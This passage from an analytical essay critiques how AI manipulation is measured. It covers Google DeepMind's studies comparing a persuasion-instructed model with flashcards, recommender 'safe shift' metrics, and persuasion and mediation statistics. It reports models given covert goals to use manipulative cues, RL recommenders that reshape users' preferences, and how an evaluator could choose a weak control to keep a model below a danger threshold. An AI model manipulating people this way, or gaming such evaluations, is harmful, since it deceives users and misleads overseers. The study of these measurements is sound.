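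The result for flipped beliefs is more robust, because the model's raw rate was highest in finance (65%, against 55% in health and 49% in policy) and substituting the health cards' rate would only lower the finance ratio from 3.44 to 2.16. But raw rates are hard to compare across domains, since a split between two funds may be easier or harder to shift than a preference between supplements. They also include people who would give a different answer the second time whatever they had read. Comparing the model with the cards at least cancels out those changes.

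The researchers acknowledge that the results could differ between domains partly because the cards did. They suggest that participants may have liked the health cards because they appeared to be reviews from a focus group, whereas the finance cards appeared to come from analysts and the policy cards from search results. The health reviews read like advertisements. In one, headed "An absolute powerhouse", a user reports that their inflammation felt 95% gone by lunchtime.

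This is much like making the patient's story the default rendering in the invented drug example. "Halves the risk" would then have a presentation effect of 70 − 64 = 6 points instead of 22, and plain percentages would have an effect of −16. The ratio of 0.73 in health is equivalent to a negative effect like this. It could mean that the model was harmless, that the cards were pushy, or that the model was simply dull. When given only a covert goal, the model averaged 2.7 out of 5 for helpfulness in health, compared with 3.9 in finance and 4.3 in policy. The researchers suspect that built-in safeguards on health topics made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

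The differences between countries call for similar caution. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The researchers infer that the results of testing AI manipulation in one country may not hold in another. That is plausible, but these comparisons pooled people who read the cards with people who talked to the model, so the differences may reflect how readily people in each country respond to any one-sided message.

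### What else differed

Even with ideal cards, the odds ratio would not isolate the effect of presentation. The model could use arguments that were on none of the cards and answer a participant's objections, and the conversation could run much longer than six short cards. The conversation was also openly with an AI, while the cards seemed to come from other people.

The researchers explain the large effects in finance by suggesting that conversation may have helped participants engage with the technical details. If so, part of the study's most striking result comes from people understanding the funds better. That would not count as manipulation under the researchers' definition, which requires circumventing or weakening a person's ability to reason.

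They chose the term "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. It covers any change in belief or behaviour relative to the cards, and honest persuasion may have caused some of it. But the main chart of the odds ratios is headed "Manipulative efficacy", and a reader who sees only the chart could easily take 4.76 as a measure of manipulation.

They also list limits unrelated to the cards. Nobody was at risk of real harm, and the study covered only text conversations between one person and one chatbot. It therefore can't show what a model might do to groups, or with highly personalized techniques aimed at vulnerable people.

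### The same comparison in a release decision

Google DeepMind (2026) describes these evaluations as the foundation for how it tests its models for harmful manipulation. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which sets out the safety assessment behind the model's release, includes an earlier, smaller version of the study with 610 participants in the UK. Some participants talked to a model that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The others read flashcards with common arguments for or against a position.

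Both Gemini 3 Pro and an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had significantly more effect than the flashcards on most measures. Neither came near the alert threshold, which is meant to warn the company before a model becomes capable of manipulation that could do severe harm. To the extent that the threshold rests on odds ratios against the cards, a more persuasive set of cards would have put both models further below it. (An evaluator could exploit this by choosing a favourable control.)

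The comparison between the two models is more robust because, if both are compared with the same cards, the odds for the cards cancel out when one odds ratio is divided by the other. It then doesn't matter how persuasive the cards were. Google DeepMind found no significant difference between the models' effects on people, although the newer one used manipulative cues more often. A fixed comparison is therefore better for comparing the persuasiveness of successive models than for judging whether any of them is dangerous.

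### Using the other chat as the default

The large study also allows a comparison that leaves out the cards. The model with only a covert goal makes a closer default for the model with instructions to use cues, because the format and the goal are the same. Dividing the odds for one by the odds for the other shows how much the instructions added:

| Outcome | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
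| Strengthened belief | 1.05 | 1.35 | 1.42 |
| Flipped belief | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.79 |

The researchers found a significant difference for both outcomes in health and for strengthened beliefs in finance, but not for the other three. So telling the model to manipulate people seems to have mattered most in health, the domain where the model looked least effective compared with the cards. This is only suggestive, because nobody tested whether the ratios differ between domains.

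This comparison doesn't hold content constant either. The model wrote its own arguments in both versions, and only the version without cues had instructions not to invent misinformation, so the facts may have differed as well as the style. Several of the cues are also partly content, because false promises and invented dangers are claims.

The default here also contains some manipulation, because the model sometimes used cues without being asked. The researchers tested a neutral version, told only to help the user reach a decision, but only on simulated users. It used cues in 1.9% of its responses, compared with 22.3% for the version with a covert goal and 64.5% for the version told to use cues. A fourth group of real participants talking to the neutral version would have been useful.

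### Manipulative cues and changes of belief

With real participants, the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations. The model used at least one of the eight listed cues in 30.3% of its responses when instructed to, and in 8.8% when given only a covert goal. But the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four policy outcomes. Almost the same number of people donated, 175 of 1,193 and 174 of 1,192. Across all three domains, nine of the twelve comparisons between the two versions showed no significant difference.

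This suggests that the cues added little to what the model could do by ordinary argument, but the count is uncertain. Another language model did the counting. It was 95% accurate on clear examples that experts had labelled, but it matched human judgements only 57% of the time on a set chosen to include difficult cases.

Some cues may also have worked while others backfired. Appeals to fear or guilt were correlated with less belief change, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on other sources of information were correlated with more. The researchers didn't randomly assign individual cues, so these correlations can't establish which cues worked. For example, the model may have used appeals to fear when a participant was already resisting.

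Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, found a similar gap between manipulative language and its effects. In their PUPPET study, 1,035 people in the UK and the US asked GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters, such as whether to start investing. There were six groups, in which the model had a harmful hidden goal, a benign one or none, each with or without personal information about the user. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

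The researchers then scored every conversation with four existing frameworks for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Of the nine resulting scores, eight had almost no correlation with how far beliefs moved (between −0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the conversation was, had a correlation of 0.137.

However, that is weak evidence that manipulative tactics don't work. PUPPET measured change in either direction and had no standard message to compare it with, so a user who wavered for unrelated reasons counted the same as one whom the model had persuaded. Most users' ratings hardly changed, but a few changed a lot. Language models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict the final rating directly, with correlations of about 0.4 between predicted and actual change. But the models also saw the initial rating, which helps predict the change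 by itself, since someone who starts at 95 has little room to go up.

### Experiments that keep the facts the same

Ideally, a test of how much presentation matters would change a message's style and keep its facts the same. Costello and colleagues came close to this in their work on conspiracy beliefs. In two versions of their first experiment, they instructed the AI to argue with facts as usual and changed only how they described the conversation to participants. Belief fell by 9.1 points among people told in advance that the AI would try to change their minds, by 11.9 among people told that they were entering a debate, and by 10.9 in the standard version.

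Adjusted for people's initial beliefs, the estimated difference from the standard version was −1.8 points for the warning (95% interval −6.1 to 2.5) and 0.7 for the debate (−3.6 to 4.9). Neither description seems to have mattered much, though the warning could have removed as much as half of the effect. However, the AI wrote its replies live, so the facts were not worded identically.

A third version, with shorter replies, shows how hard it is to change style alone. Asking the AI to be brief cut its replies from 1,226 to 588 words per conversation, but also cut the number of factual claims from 26 to 18. Belief fell by 13.8 points, which was not reliably different from the fall with the standard version. Length and content changed together, so their effects could have cancelled out.

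Their second experiment, with 903 people, is directly relevant to using cards as a control. One group had a conversation with the AI, and another read a single message the AI had written in response to their stated reasons for believing the theory. A third group chatted about something irrelevant, such as cats and dogs. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the single message and 1.4 after the irrelevant chat. The researchers estimate that the message had 79% of the conversation's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%.

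Static text that responds to the reader's own reasons can therefore have most of the effect of a conversation, at least on conspiracy beliefs. Google DeepMind's cards were the same for everyone with a given topic and side, so the model's advantage over them in finance may come more from tailored arguments than from the back-and-forth. A tailored message that used the arguments from the conversation would have been a more informative control.

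Tone can also affect different measures of persuasion in different ways. Wu, Jobanputra and Demberg (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, varied the detail and the confidence of AI answers in an experiment with 304 people. Detailed answers with medium confidence went with the largest changes of belief overall. Highly confident answers tended to shift how strongly people held a belief, but they led fewer people to change sides. On Google DeepMind's measures, a more confident model might therefore do better at strengthening beliefs and worse at flipping them. (Confidence is not purely a matter of tone, since it also tells the reader how sure the source is.)

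## Recommender systems compared with random recommendations

Google DeepMind's odds ratios depended heavily on the cards its researchers happened to write. The default can instead be chosen at random. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed this for recommenders in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, a year before Carroll's paper on characterizing manipulation. They compare the preferences a recommender induces in its users with those the same users would have developed if it had picked items at random. Random picks can lead a user in many directions, so the researchers average over them, which makes this an early averaged comparison. It varies which items people see rather than how the items are worded, but the arithmetic is much the same as for messages.

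### Safe shifts

It is hard to say in general which changes of taste are bad, so Carroll and colleagues name a few changes they are fairly willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, and measure how far the actual change departs from these.

Their first candidate for comparison is the user's initial preferences, so any change from them counts. They call this very crude because people's tastes change all the time. Their second is natural preference shifts, the changes a user would undergo with a random recommender. Ideally, they would like to know how tastes would evolve in someone who could see and digest all the available content. Nobody can collect data on such a person, but random recommendations at least don't steer the user.

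To measure distance, they use engagement, which is higher the better an item fits the user's preferences. Let xₜ be the item the user picks at step t, uₜ the preferences they have by then, and sₜ the preferences they would have had on a safe path. The distance is

D = sum over t of (xₜ · uₜ − xₜ · sₜ)

The first term is the user's engagement with the item, and the second is the engagement they would have had with the same item on the safe path. If people enjoy a feed only because it has changed them, the distance is large. But the formula counts only tastes that affect engagement with the items people pick. If a feed of political videos makes someone lose interest in local news but doesn't change their interest in politics, the distance is zero. The researchers say that other measures could easily replace this one.

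### Expected and nearest distance

Random recommendations produce a family of safe paths. For a family, Carroll and colleagues use the expected distance, which is the probability-weighted average over all the paths. They could have used the distance to the nearest path instead, which can lead to a different verdict.

In an invented example, a user picks three political videos in a row, and random recommendations would have led to one of three equally likely paths:

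| Path | Video 1 | Video 2 | Video 3 | Total engagement | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | |
| Safe: interest grows anyway | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 | 1 |
| Safe: interest stays the same | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Safe: interest fades | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 8 |

The expected distance is 5 and the nearest distance is 1. If the designer investigates any distance above 3, they would investigate this recommender under the expected rule but not under the nearest rule.

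Because the formula only subtracts, the expected distance is also the actual total minus the average safe total, 12 − 7 = 5. This is the same as the averaged design, except that it measures engagement instead of belief. The nearest rule is more like the range rule for messages, which accepts any message that resembles at least one admissible rendering. The set-based formula would use the largest distance, 8.

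Carroll and colleagues say their philosophy is to trust that things won't go too badly if a recommender stays close to the family of safe shifts. That sounds more like the nearest rule than the expected rule, which can flag even a user who is exactly on a safe path. For example, a user on the first path, with a total of 11, is 4 away from the average.

But the nearest rule can miss a recommender's effect on a whole population. Suppose a recommender puts every user on the first safe path, while random recommendations would have put only a third of them there. The nearest distance is zero for everyone, although the recommender has made all its users alike, while the expected distance is 4. If the recommender had left a third of the users on each path, and they had all picked the same videos, their expected distances would have been 4, −1 and −3, which average zero.

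This cancelling can also hide a problem. If the three safe totals were 20, 8 and 8, the distances would be −8, 4 and 4, and the expected distance would be zero even though no safe path came close to the actual one. The expected rule would clear the recommender, while the nearest rule, using absolute distances, would flag it.

### Two attractors on a circle

Nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues tested their method on simulated users. Each user's taste was a direction on a circle, and most users started near 130°. Users tended to move towards tastes that they expected future feeds to satisfy, based on the current feed. Users around 80° and 270° chose less erratically, which let a recommender get more engagement from them, so these two regions acted as attractors.

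With random recommendations, tastes stayed fairly spread out but drifted towards one attractor. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximize long-term engagement drove users' tastes to the other attractor and concentrated them there. A recommender that maximized only immediate engagement had a weaker effect in the same direction.

The researchers then trained penalized versions of both. They scored each recommender on its users' actual engagement, and on what engagement with the same items would have been under the users' initial preferences and under their natural preferences:

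| Recommender | Actual | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, unpenalized | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning, unpenalized | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Subtracting the natural column from the actual one gives the expected distance from natural preferences. For reinforcement learning, the penalty cut this distance from 8.58 to 0.71, but it also cut engagement by about 30%. The researchers call that loss slight, though a company might disagree.

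The summed score contains the same terms, equally weighted, that the researchers used to train the penalized systems. The rise from 6.33 to 16.05 therefore shows that the training worked, but provides little evidence about whether users were better off. The two unpenalized systems are a fairer test of the metric because neither was trained on the extra terms. The reinforcement learning system scored 35% lower than the short-sighted one, consistent with the stronger shift visible in plots of users' tastes. However, the researchers judged by eye which shifts looked unwanted.

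The sum also combines a fixed comparison, against users' initial preferences, with an averaged one, against their natural preferences. Carroll and colleagues present this as a hedge against uncertainty about how to value a change of preference.

The researchers simulated both the users and the rules by which their preferences changed, and set up the simulation so that reinforcement learning would act on its incentive to manipulate. They acknowledge that this won't happen in every real setting, and that real people's preferences also depend on beliefs about the world, which the simulation left out.

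A designer working with real users would have to estimate the metric. The researchers imitated this by training a user model only on the simulated users' choices, then training recommenders on that model. The unpenalized recommender had a true score of 3.36, but the model's estimate was 7.17. The model still ranked both penalized systems above both unpenalized ones, so it was more useful for comparing recommenders than for judging how much harm one was doing. Its training data was also favourable, because half of the histories came from a recommender that showed a random selection 80% of the time, which few real platforms are likely to do.

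### Is a random feed neutral?

A random selection reflects the pool it is drawn from. In the simulation, the researchers spread the content evenly around the circle, so a random feed favoured no particular taste. Real pools are rarely so even. If most of the videos on a platform are angry, a random feed is mostly angry too, and "natural" preferences are the ones people develop by watching mostly angry videos. Earlier recommenders have probably shaped the pool as well, since people who make videos have reason to make the kind that gets recommended.

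An experiment on the Chinese video app Kuaishou shows how much a comparison with random recommendations can depend on the pool they come from. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers inserted random videos into the feeds of 27,285 users over about two weeks, without telling them. The random videos came from a pool of 7,583 that the researchers had sampled and cleared of advertisements and other spam, while the same users' ordinary recommendations over a month covered about 32 million videos. The smaller pool may suit the researchers' purpose of getting unbiased data for testing recommenders. But as a standard for natural preferences, it would show how people develop in a feed that someone had already cleaned up. The data also couldn't reveal much about long-term changes, because each user saw only about 43 random videos among thousands of ordinary ones.

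An even pool would not solve the problem, because the simulated users still drifted towards an attractor, and those of Farquhar and colleagues also drifted under random recommendations. A random feed also differs from having no recommender. People without one would search, ask friends or do something else, rather than watch whatever comes up.

Carroll and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. Their list of safe shifts is deliberately incomplete, so they allow that shifts other than natural ones may be acceptable, and they accept that the method will penalize some safe recommenders. A large distance is therefore a reason to examine a recommender more closely, but it doesn't establish manipulation.

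This reply answers the complaint that the method is too strict, at least for auditing. An auditor who finds that a language-learning feed has given people a taste for French films can approve the change. In training, nobody reviews individual cases, so the recommender learns to avoid such changes. The reply also does little to help when the method is too lenient. If the pool is slanted, a recommender that reproduces the slant gets a small distance, so nothing prompts an auditor to look.

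### Other baselines

Most audits of social media use a different baseline, the reverse-chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) summarizes an experiment in which Twitter and academic researchers randomly assigned about 2 million users to such a feed. Compared with that feed, Twitter's ranking algorithm amplified right-leaning politicians and news sources more than left-leaning ones. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes an audit of X (formerly Twitter) that uses the same baseline. These studies measure what people see, not how their preferences change.

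Real people use chronological feeds, so researchers can observe their responses instead of simulating them. But these feeds give the most space to whoever posts most often, so they are hardly neutral.

In *A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023), an auditor compares a user's feed with a baseline feed drawn only from content the user has agreed to see. By default, the baseline still picks items from this pool uniformly at random. The user's agreement is a reason to use this pool rather than whatever the platform happens to hold, although earlier recommendations may have influenced what the user agreed to.

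### Changes that people want

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to the random baseline for another reason. They find the idea of penalizing the wrong kind of shift promising, but say that "the execution is lacking" because it ignores what users want their preferences to be. For example, one author dislikes mushrooms but wants to like them. If a recommender led him to like mushrooms and random recommendations would not have, the change would count against the recommender.

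As a remedy, they propose learning people's preferences about their own preferences, and perhaps asking for consent before showing people something likely to change their preferences. They concede that a recommender could then try to manipulate these higher-level preferences, and they don't know how easy that would be.

Carroll later moved from random recommendations to a more general baseline. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe an objective called the natural shifts reward. It scores each outcome by the preferences the person would have had if the AI had done nothing, averaged over the ways those preferences might have developed. They treat a random recommender as one attempt to approximate doing nothing, and note that the right baseline for recommenders is disputed.

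They also show that the objective can go wrong even if the baseline is exactly right. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one. Left alone, he never tries. An assistant that maximizes the natural shifts reward pushes him into poetry, because the calculation uses only the preferences of the Derek who never became a poet. The objective also gives no credit for helping someone develop better preferences than they would have reached alone.

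One of their alternatives, ParetoUD, is closer to the set-based design. It accepts a policy only if the policy is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person could come to have. It then selects an acceptable policy that no other acceptable policy improves on under some of these sets without being worse under others.

The requirement is often too strict to be useful. Suppose Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy videos, but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. Every policy that shows him the videos fails the requirement under his original preferences, so the only option left is to do nothing. That seems right for Bob, but one unusual set of preferences could also block a change that all the others favour, much as one dull rendering can determine the smallest shift. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives and found that each either risks undesirable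 influence or is too cautious to be practical.

### Drawing renderings at random

For messages, an evaluator can use a randomly chosen presentation of the same content as the comparison. The sender then doesn't choose what the message is compared with, but any bias in the set of available presentations remains. For example, most existing messages about a drug might lead with the relative risk.

Even a uniform draw depends on how the evaluator counts renderings. In the invented drug example, four equally likely renderings gave a mean belief of 57 and "halves the risk" a presentation effect of 13. Suppose the stock also contains two trivially reworded versions of "halves the risk", each of which leaves the reader's belief at 70. With all six equally likely, the mean rises to 61.3 and the effect falls to 8.7, even though nobody has added a new way of presenting the drug or intended to alter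 the result.

Randomly chosen renderings can also shift readers, just as random recommendations can cause drift. If a health assistant picks each rendering at random from the same stock that the evaluator uses, its average presentation effect is zero by definition, however slanted the stock. In this example, its readers would still end up at 61.3 on average, compared with 48 if they had all seen plain percentages.

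An evaluator could also draw facts at random. Someone who tells you only about plane crashes would probably fail a comparison with facts drawn at random from everything known about flying. If the evaluator drew the facts from news reports instead, crashes would be heavily over-represented, because journalists rarely report uneventful flights.

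## Persuasion experiments that average over many wordings

Carroll and colleagues averaged over random recommendations to get a neutral standard. Persuasion researchers began averaging over texts to separate the effect of one feature, such as a metaphor, from the effects of everything else in a particular text. Suppose one group reads a message with a metaphor, another reads a message without one, and the first group is more persuaded. The metaphor may be the cause, but so may any other difference between the two messages. Recruiting more readers doesn't help, because they all read the same two messages.

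### One text per condition

The psychologist Herbert Clark named this problem the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973. If a researcher finds that people read 20 nouns faster than 20 verbs, the usual statistical test shows whether new people would probably do the same with those 40 words. It treats the people as a sample but the words as fixed. To support a claim about nouns and verbs in general, the test has to treat the words as a sample too.

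Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments of this kind and found that tests which allow for only one source of variation, people or words, can exceed the intended rate of false positives at least tenfold in extreme cases. A test meant to give false positives 5% of the time would then give them at least half the time. Tests that allow for both sources can miss real effects when the words differ little. Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) write in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"* that Clark's critique changed how psychologists analysed their data for the next two decades, although misconceptions about it were common.

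Jackson and Jacobs (1983) brought the argument to persuasion research in *Generalizing about Messages*. They wanted experimenters to use several messages for each condition and to treat the differences between those messages as random variation, as Brashers and Jackson (1999) recount in *Changing Conceptions of "Message Effects"*. Morley, a critic, preferred to keep single-message experiments and pool their results later. *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* defends the many-message design as more dependable, efficient and practical.

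A little arithmetic shows why. Let the true effects of texts of one type have a standard deviation of s, and let readers' responses to any one text have a standard deviation of r. With k texts and n readers, each of whom reads one text, the standard error of the type's average is

√(s²/k + r²/n)

If s is 6 points, r is 25 and 1,000 people all read the same text, the standard error is 6.05. Increasing the number of readers to 10,000 only reduces it to 6.0, but spreading the original 1,000 readers over 24 texts reduces it to about 1.5.

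### 336 political arguments

In *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021) tested 14 rhetorical elements, such as metaphors, appeals to expert authority and attacks on opponents' motives. They used 24 arguments for each element, one for and one against each of 12 British policy proposals, such as a sugar tax and a third runway at Heathrow. They adapted many of the 336 arguments from parliamentary debates and wrote the rest themselves.

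In June 2019, 3,317 people each compared pairs of arguments on four of the issues. Both arguments in a pair were about the same policy. A quarter of the pairs had two arguments in favour, a quarter had two against, and half had one of each. People said which argument was more persuasive, or that the two were about the same.

Blumenau and Lauderdale then estimated a strength for each argument, so that the gap between two strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. They divided this strength into three parts:

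strength = side of the issue + rhetorical element + individual text

The first part accounts for the popularity of the policy and cancels out when both arguments are on the same side. Each argument appeared in only 79 comparisons on average, which is too few to judge it precisely, but the 24 arguments that share an element appeared about 1,900 times in total.

The average differences between elements were modest. Appeals to authority ranked highest, though the model's estimated probability that they were really the strongest was only 53%. Metaphors and personal attacks were clearly the weakest. In earlier experiments, metaphors appeared to have large effects on how people think about problems such as crime, but researchers seldom compared them with other kinds of rhetoric.

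Arguments that shared an element differed much more. Comparisons with other countries were among the strongest arguments for nationalizing the railways but among the weakest for extending surveillance powers. An appeal to national greatness worked fairly well against fracking but badly against the Heathrow runway. Metaphors varied less. In comparisons between arguments on the same side, the standard deviation of strength across all arguments was 0.47. A gap of that size multiplies the odds of a favourable verdict by about 1.6.

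Some of the variation was systematic, in that an element that worked well in the argument for a policy also tended to work well in the argument against it (a correlation of 0.44). So a kind of rhetoric can suit a particular topic, and a result from testing it on one topic may not hold for others.

People may not know what persuades them, so Blumenau and Lauderdale ran a second experiment with 6,600 new participants. Each participant read a paragraph for a policy and a paragraph against it, then gave their own view. One paragraph used the strongest arguments for its side, and the other used the weakest for its side. Swapping which side had the strong arguments changed support for the sugar tax by 19 percentage points (95% interval 13 to 24). Support generally changed more on issues with a larger estimated gap between strong and weak arguments, which suggests that the original ratings reflected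 real differences in persuasiveness.

The messages differed in content as well as presentation, so these averages don't isolate the effect of presentation. An appeal to authority, for example, reports that a named body supports the policy, which is evidence. The study also shows that the average effect of a type of message is a poor guide to the effect of a single text. An evaluator who learned that country comparisons were middling on average would know very little about how persuasive the next one would be. Similarly, if patients' stories raise belief by 10 points on average, a given story may raise it by 25 or not at all.

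### Which renderings count, and for how much

Blumenau and Lauderdale weighted every issue equally, and they left out personal stories because they found it too hard to write one for each issue. A different selection could have produced a different ranking. Political scientists have studied how results depend on such selections most closely in conjoint experiments, surveys that vary several attributes at once. For example, a participant chooses between two invented candidates whose age, sex, party and policies are random. The researcher draws these profiles from a distribution chosen in advance, as *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) describes, and usually reports the effect of one attribute averaged over all the others.

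According to *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022), 88% of the articles that used conjoint experiments in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 made every value of each attribute equally likely. Fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their distribution in the main text. An influential earlier paper had recommended equal probabilities unless there was a strong reason to use others.

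The choice of probabilities can change the conclusion. De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Ono and Burden in which 1,583 people each judged ten pairs of candidates. With equal probabilities, being a woman made almost no difference to a candidate for Congress (−0.09 percentage points, with an interval from −1.71 to 1.48). But equal probabilities generate many candidates unlike anyone who actually runs. When they weighted the profiles to resemble real members of Congress, Republican women were at a disadvantage and Democratic women had an advantage. The results for presidential candidates hardly changed, because the effect of their sex depended little on their other attributes.

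So the weights matter when the effect of one feature depends on the others, which seems likely for messages too. In an invented example, opening with a patient's story raises belief in a drug by 16 points if the figures follow as text, but lowers it by 4 if they follow as a diagram, perhaps because the diagram makes the story look like padding. The average effect of the story depends on how common diagrams are:

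| Share of messages with a diagram | Average effect of the story |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 80% | 0 |

These figures are all correct, but they describe different populations of messages. De la Cuesta and colleagues recommend choosing the distribution to fit the question, either when drawing the profiles or by reweighting the results afterwards. If no natural distribution exists, they suggest trying several. An evaluator of AI messages could do the same, and a presentation effect that held under several plausible reference distributions would be far more convincing than one that depended on a single set of weights.

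### Opposite effects on different readers

An experiment also averages over readers. Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik (2022) pointed out that the usual average in a conjoint experiment mixes the direction of people's preferences with their intensity. Someone who cares strongly about a candidate's sex chooses by it in nearly every pair, while someone who cares slightly chooses by it only when the candidates are otherwise close. A minority with strong preferences can therefore outweigh a majority with weak ones. The same can happen with wording. If a story lowers belief by 5 points in 60% of readers and raises it by 20 in the other 40%, the average effect is +5, even though belief fell in most readers.

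In an extreme case, the average effect can be zero even though the wording changed every reader's belief. This would happen if, compared with the plain version, a chatty version of the drug message raised belief by 20 points in half its readers and lowered it by 20 points in the other half.

Sometimes the spread of beliefs shows a difference that the mean hides. If the plain version leaves everyone at 48 and the chatty one splits them evenly between 68 and 28, anyone who plots the results will notice. But suppose the plain version leaves the younger half of readers at 38 and the older half at 58, and the chatty version does the reverse. Both versions then produce the same mean and the same spread, and an evaluator who didn't record age, or something related to it, would see two identical sets of beliefs.

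Opposite effects on different readers can also cancel out in fixed and set-based comparisons, because evaluators normally average over readers there too.

Blumenau and Lauderdale's data are fairly reassuring, because arguments that worked on one group tended to work on the others. An argument's strength among men had a correlation of 0.88 with its strength among women, and the correlation between people with and without degrees was 0.94. The lowest correlation they report, between Conservative and Labour voters, was 0.46, which leaves room for many exceptions. A group's average can also hide opposite effects among its members.

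### An indirect effect that no individual has

Averages can also show an effect where there is none. This happens with a popular solution to a problem that came up with path-specific objectives, which is that an experiment can't observe how the same reader would have replied to two different openings. Statisticians call an intermediate variable such as the reply a mediator. Let M(a) be the value that a person's mediator would take under treatment a, and M(a*) its value under the alternative a*. The natural indirect effect is the average difference that this change in the mediator makes to the outcome Y:

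E[Y(a, M(a))] − E[Y(a, M(a*))]

Researchers need strong assumptions to estimate it, so many use a randomized interventional effect instead:

E[Y(a, G(a))] − E[Y(a, G(a*))]

Here G(a) is a random draw from the mediator's values under a among people with the same recorded background, so the value a person gets may not be their own. This effect requires weaker assumptions, but *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (Miles, 2022) proved that it can be non-zero even when no individual has an indirect effect.

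In his counterexample, the treatment changes the mediator only for people whose mediator doesn't affect their outcome. For everyone else, the mediator affects the outcome, but the treatment doesn't change the mediator. The random draws break the link between people and their own mediators, so the second group is assigned changes that happened only in the first.

The same thing can happen when an evaluator compares two versions of an AI assistant and treats the rendering as the mediator. Suppose half the readers are indifferent to wording and never take the drug. The other half are receptive and take it if and only if the message leads with "halves the risk". For indifferent readers, the old version never leads with this and the new version always does. For receptive readers, both versions lead with it half the time, and each reader would get the same rendering from either version. The evaluator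 can't tell the two kinds of reader apart.

| | Indifferent readers | Receptive readers | All readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get "halves the risk" from the old version | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Get "halves the risk" from the new version | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Take the drug after their own message, either version | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Take the drug after a random draw from the old version's messages | 0% | 25% | 12.5% |
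| Take the drug after a random draw from the new version's messages | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |

The update changed nobody's decision, yet the interventional effect is 37.5 − 12.5 = 25 percentage points. (For a yes-or-no outcome, the effect in Miles's counterexample can come arbitrarily close to 25 points in either direction.) An ordinary experiment that randomly assigned readers to the two versions, and let each version write its own messages, would correctly show no difference. The false effect appears only when the evaluator redraws the renderings to isolate the effect of presentation.

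VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, who helped develop these effects, had expected such an objection. They argued that the problem would arise only in extremely unusual settings, because it requires that there be no overlap at all between the people whose mediator changes and the people whom the mediator affects. They seem right that a complete lack of overlap would be extremely unusual. Miles replies that ruling it out requires an added assumption. He also shows that assuming some overlap isn't enough to get the direction right, because the interventional effect can still be negative even if every individual effect is positive or zero.

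For personalized messages, the opposite error may be more of a worry. Suppose half the readers take the drug only if the message opens with a patient's story, and the other half only if it opens with "halves the risk". The old assistant picks an opening at random, while the new assistant has learned which opening works on each reader, so the share of readers who take the drug rises from 50% to 100%. All the new assistant's influence comes from matching the opening to the reader, and random draws from its messages remove that matching. Because both assistants send the two openings equally often, the draws give the same result for both, and the interventional effect is zero.

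### One reader or many

It is therefore hard to show from averages that a message manipulated a particular person. If a randomized comparison of two renderings finds a real average difference, the wording must have affected somebody, but the average doesn't identify who. If it finds no difference, opposite effects may have cancelled out. A non-zero interventional effect doesn't even establish that the wording affected anyone. More data won't settle the question for one reader, as Miles notes.

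One reply is that evaluators rarely need a conclusion about an individual reader. A company deciding whether to release an assistant, or a regulator deciding whether to restrict it, is choosing a policy for a population. Miles accepts that interventional effects can answer questions of this kind. His example is a study of HIV patients in Nigeria, where the mediator was how consistently they took their drugs. The estimated effect was 0.0014 and not statistically significant. He argues that even if it were exactly right, it would not, without stronger assumptions, be evidence that adherence mediated the effect of the drug regimen for any patient. It would still be a valid prediction about an intervention. For patients on one regimen, the risk of treatment failure would be 0.14 percentage points higher if their adherence were drawn at random from the levels typical of that regimen rather than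 the other.

Researchers who study health disparities ask similar questions, such as how far a gap between two groups would shrink if the disadvantaged group had the other's distribution of some risk factor. The equivalent question for messages is how much average belief would change if an assistant used a plainer mix of renderings. The 25 points in the example above correctly answer that question, because receptive readers would respond if the assistant started sending them different openings.

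Evaluators can also narrow the population. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (2019) explains that interventional effects are defined for groups of people who share recorded characteristics, whereas natural effects start from the individual. If the evaluator recorded whether each reader was indifferent or receptive and drew renderings only from messages sent to readers of the same kind, the false effect of 25 points would disappear, and the missing effect would reappear in the personalized example. But the evaluator has to know which characteristics matter, and an assistant that adapts to a reader during a long conversation may detect some that the evaluator never recorded.

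## Language models as rewriters and as simulated readers

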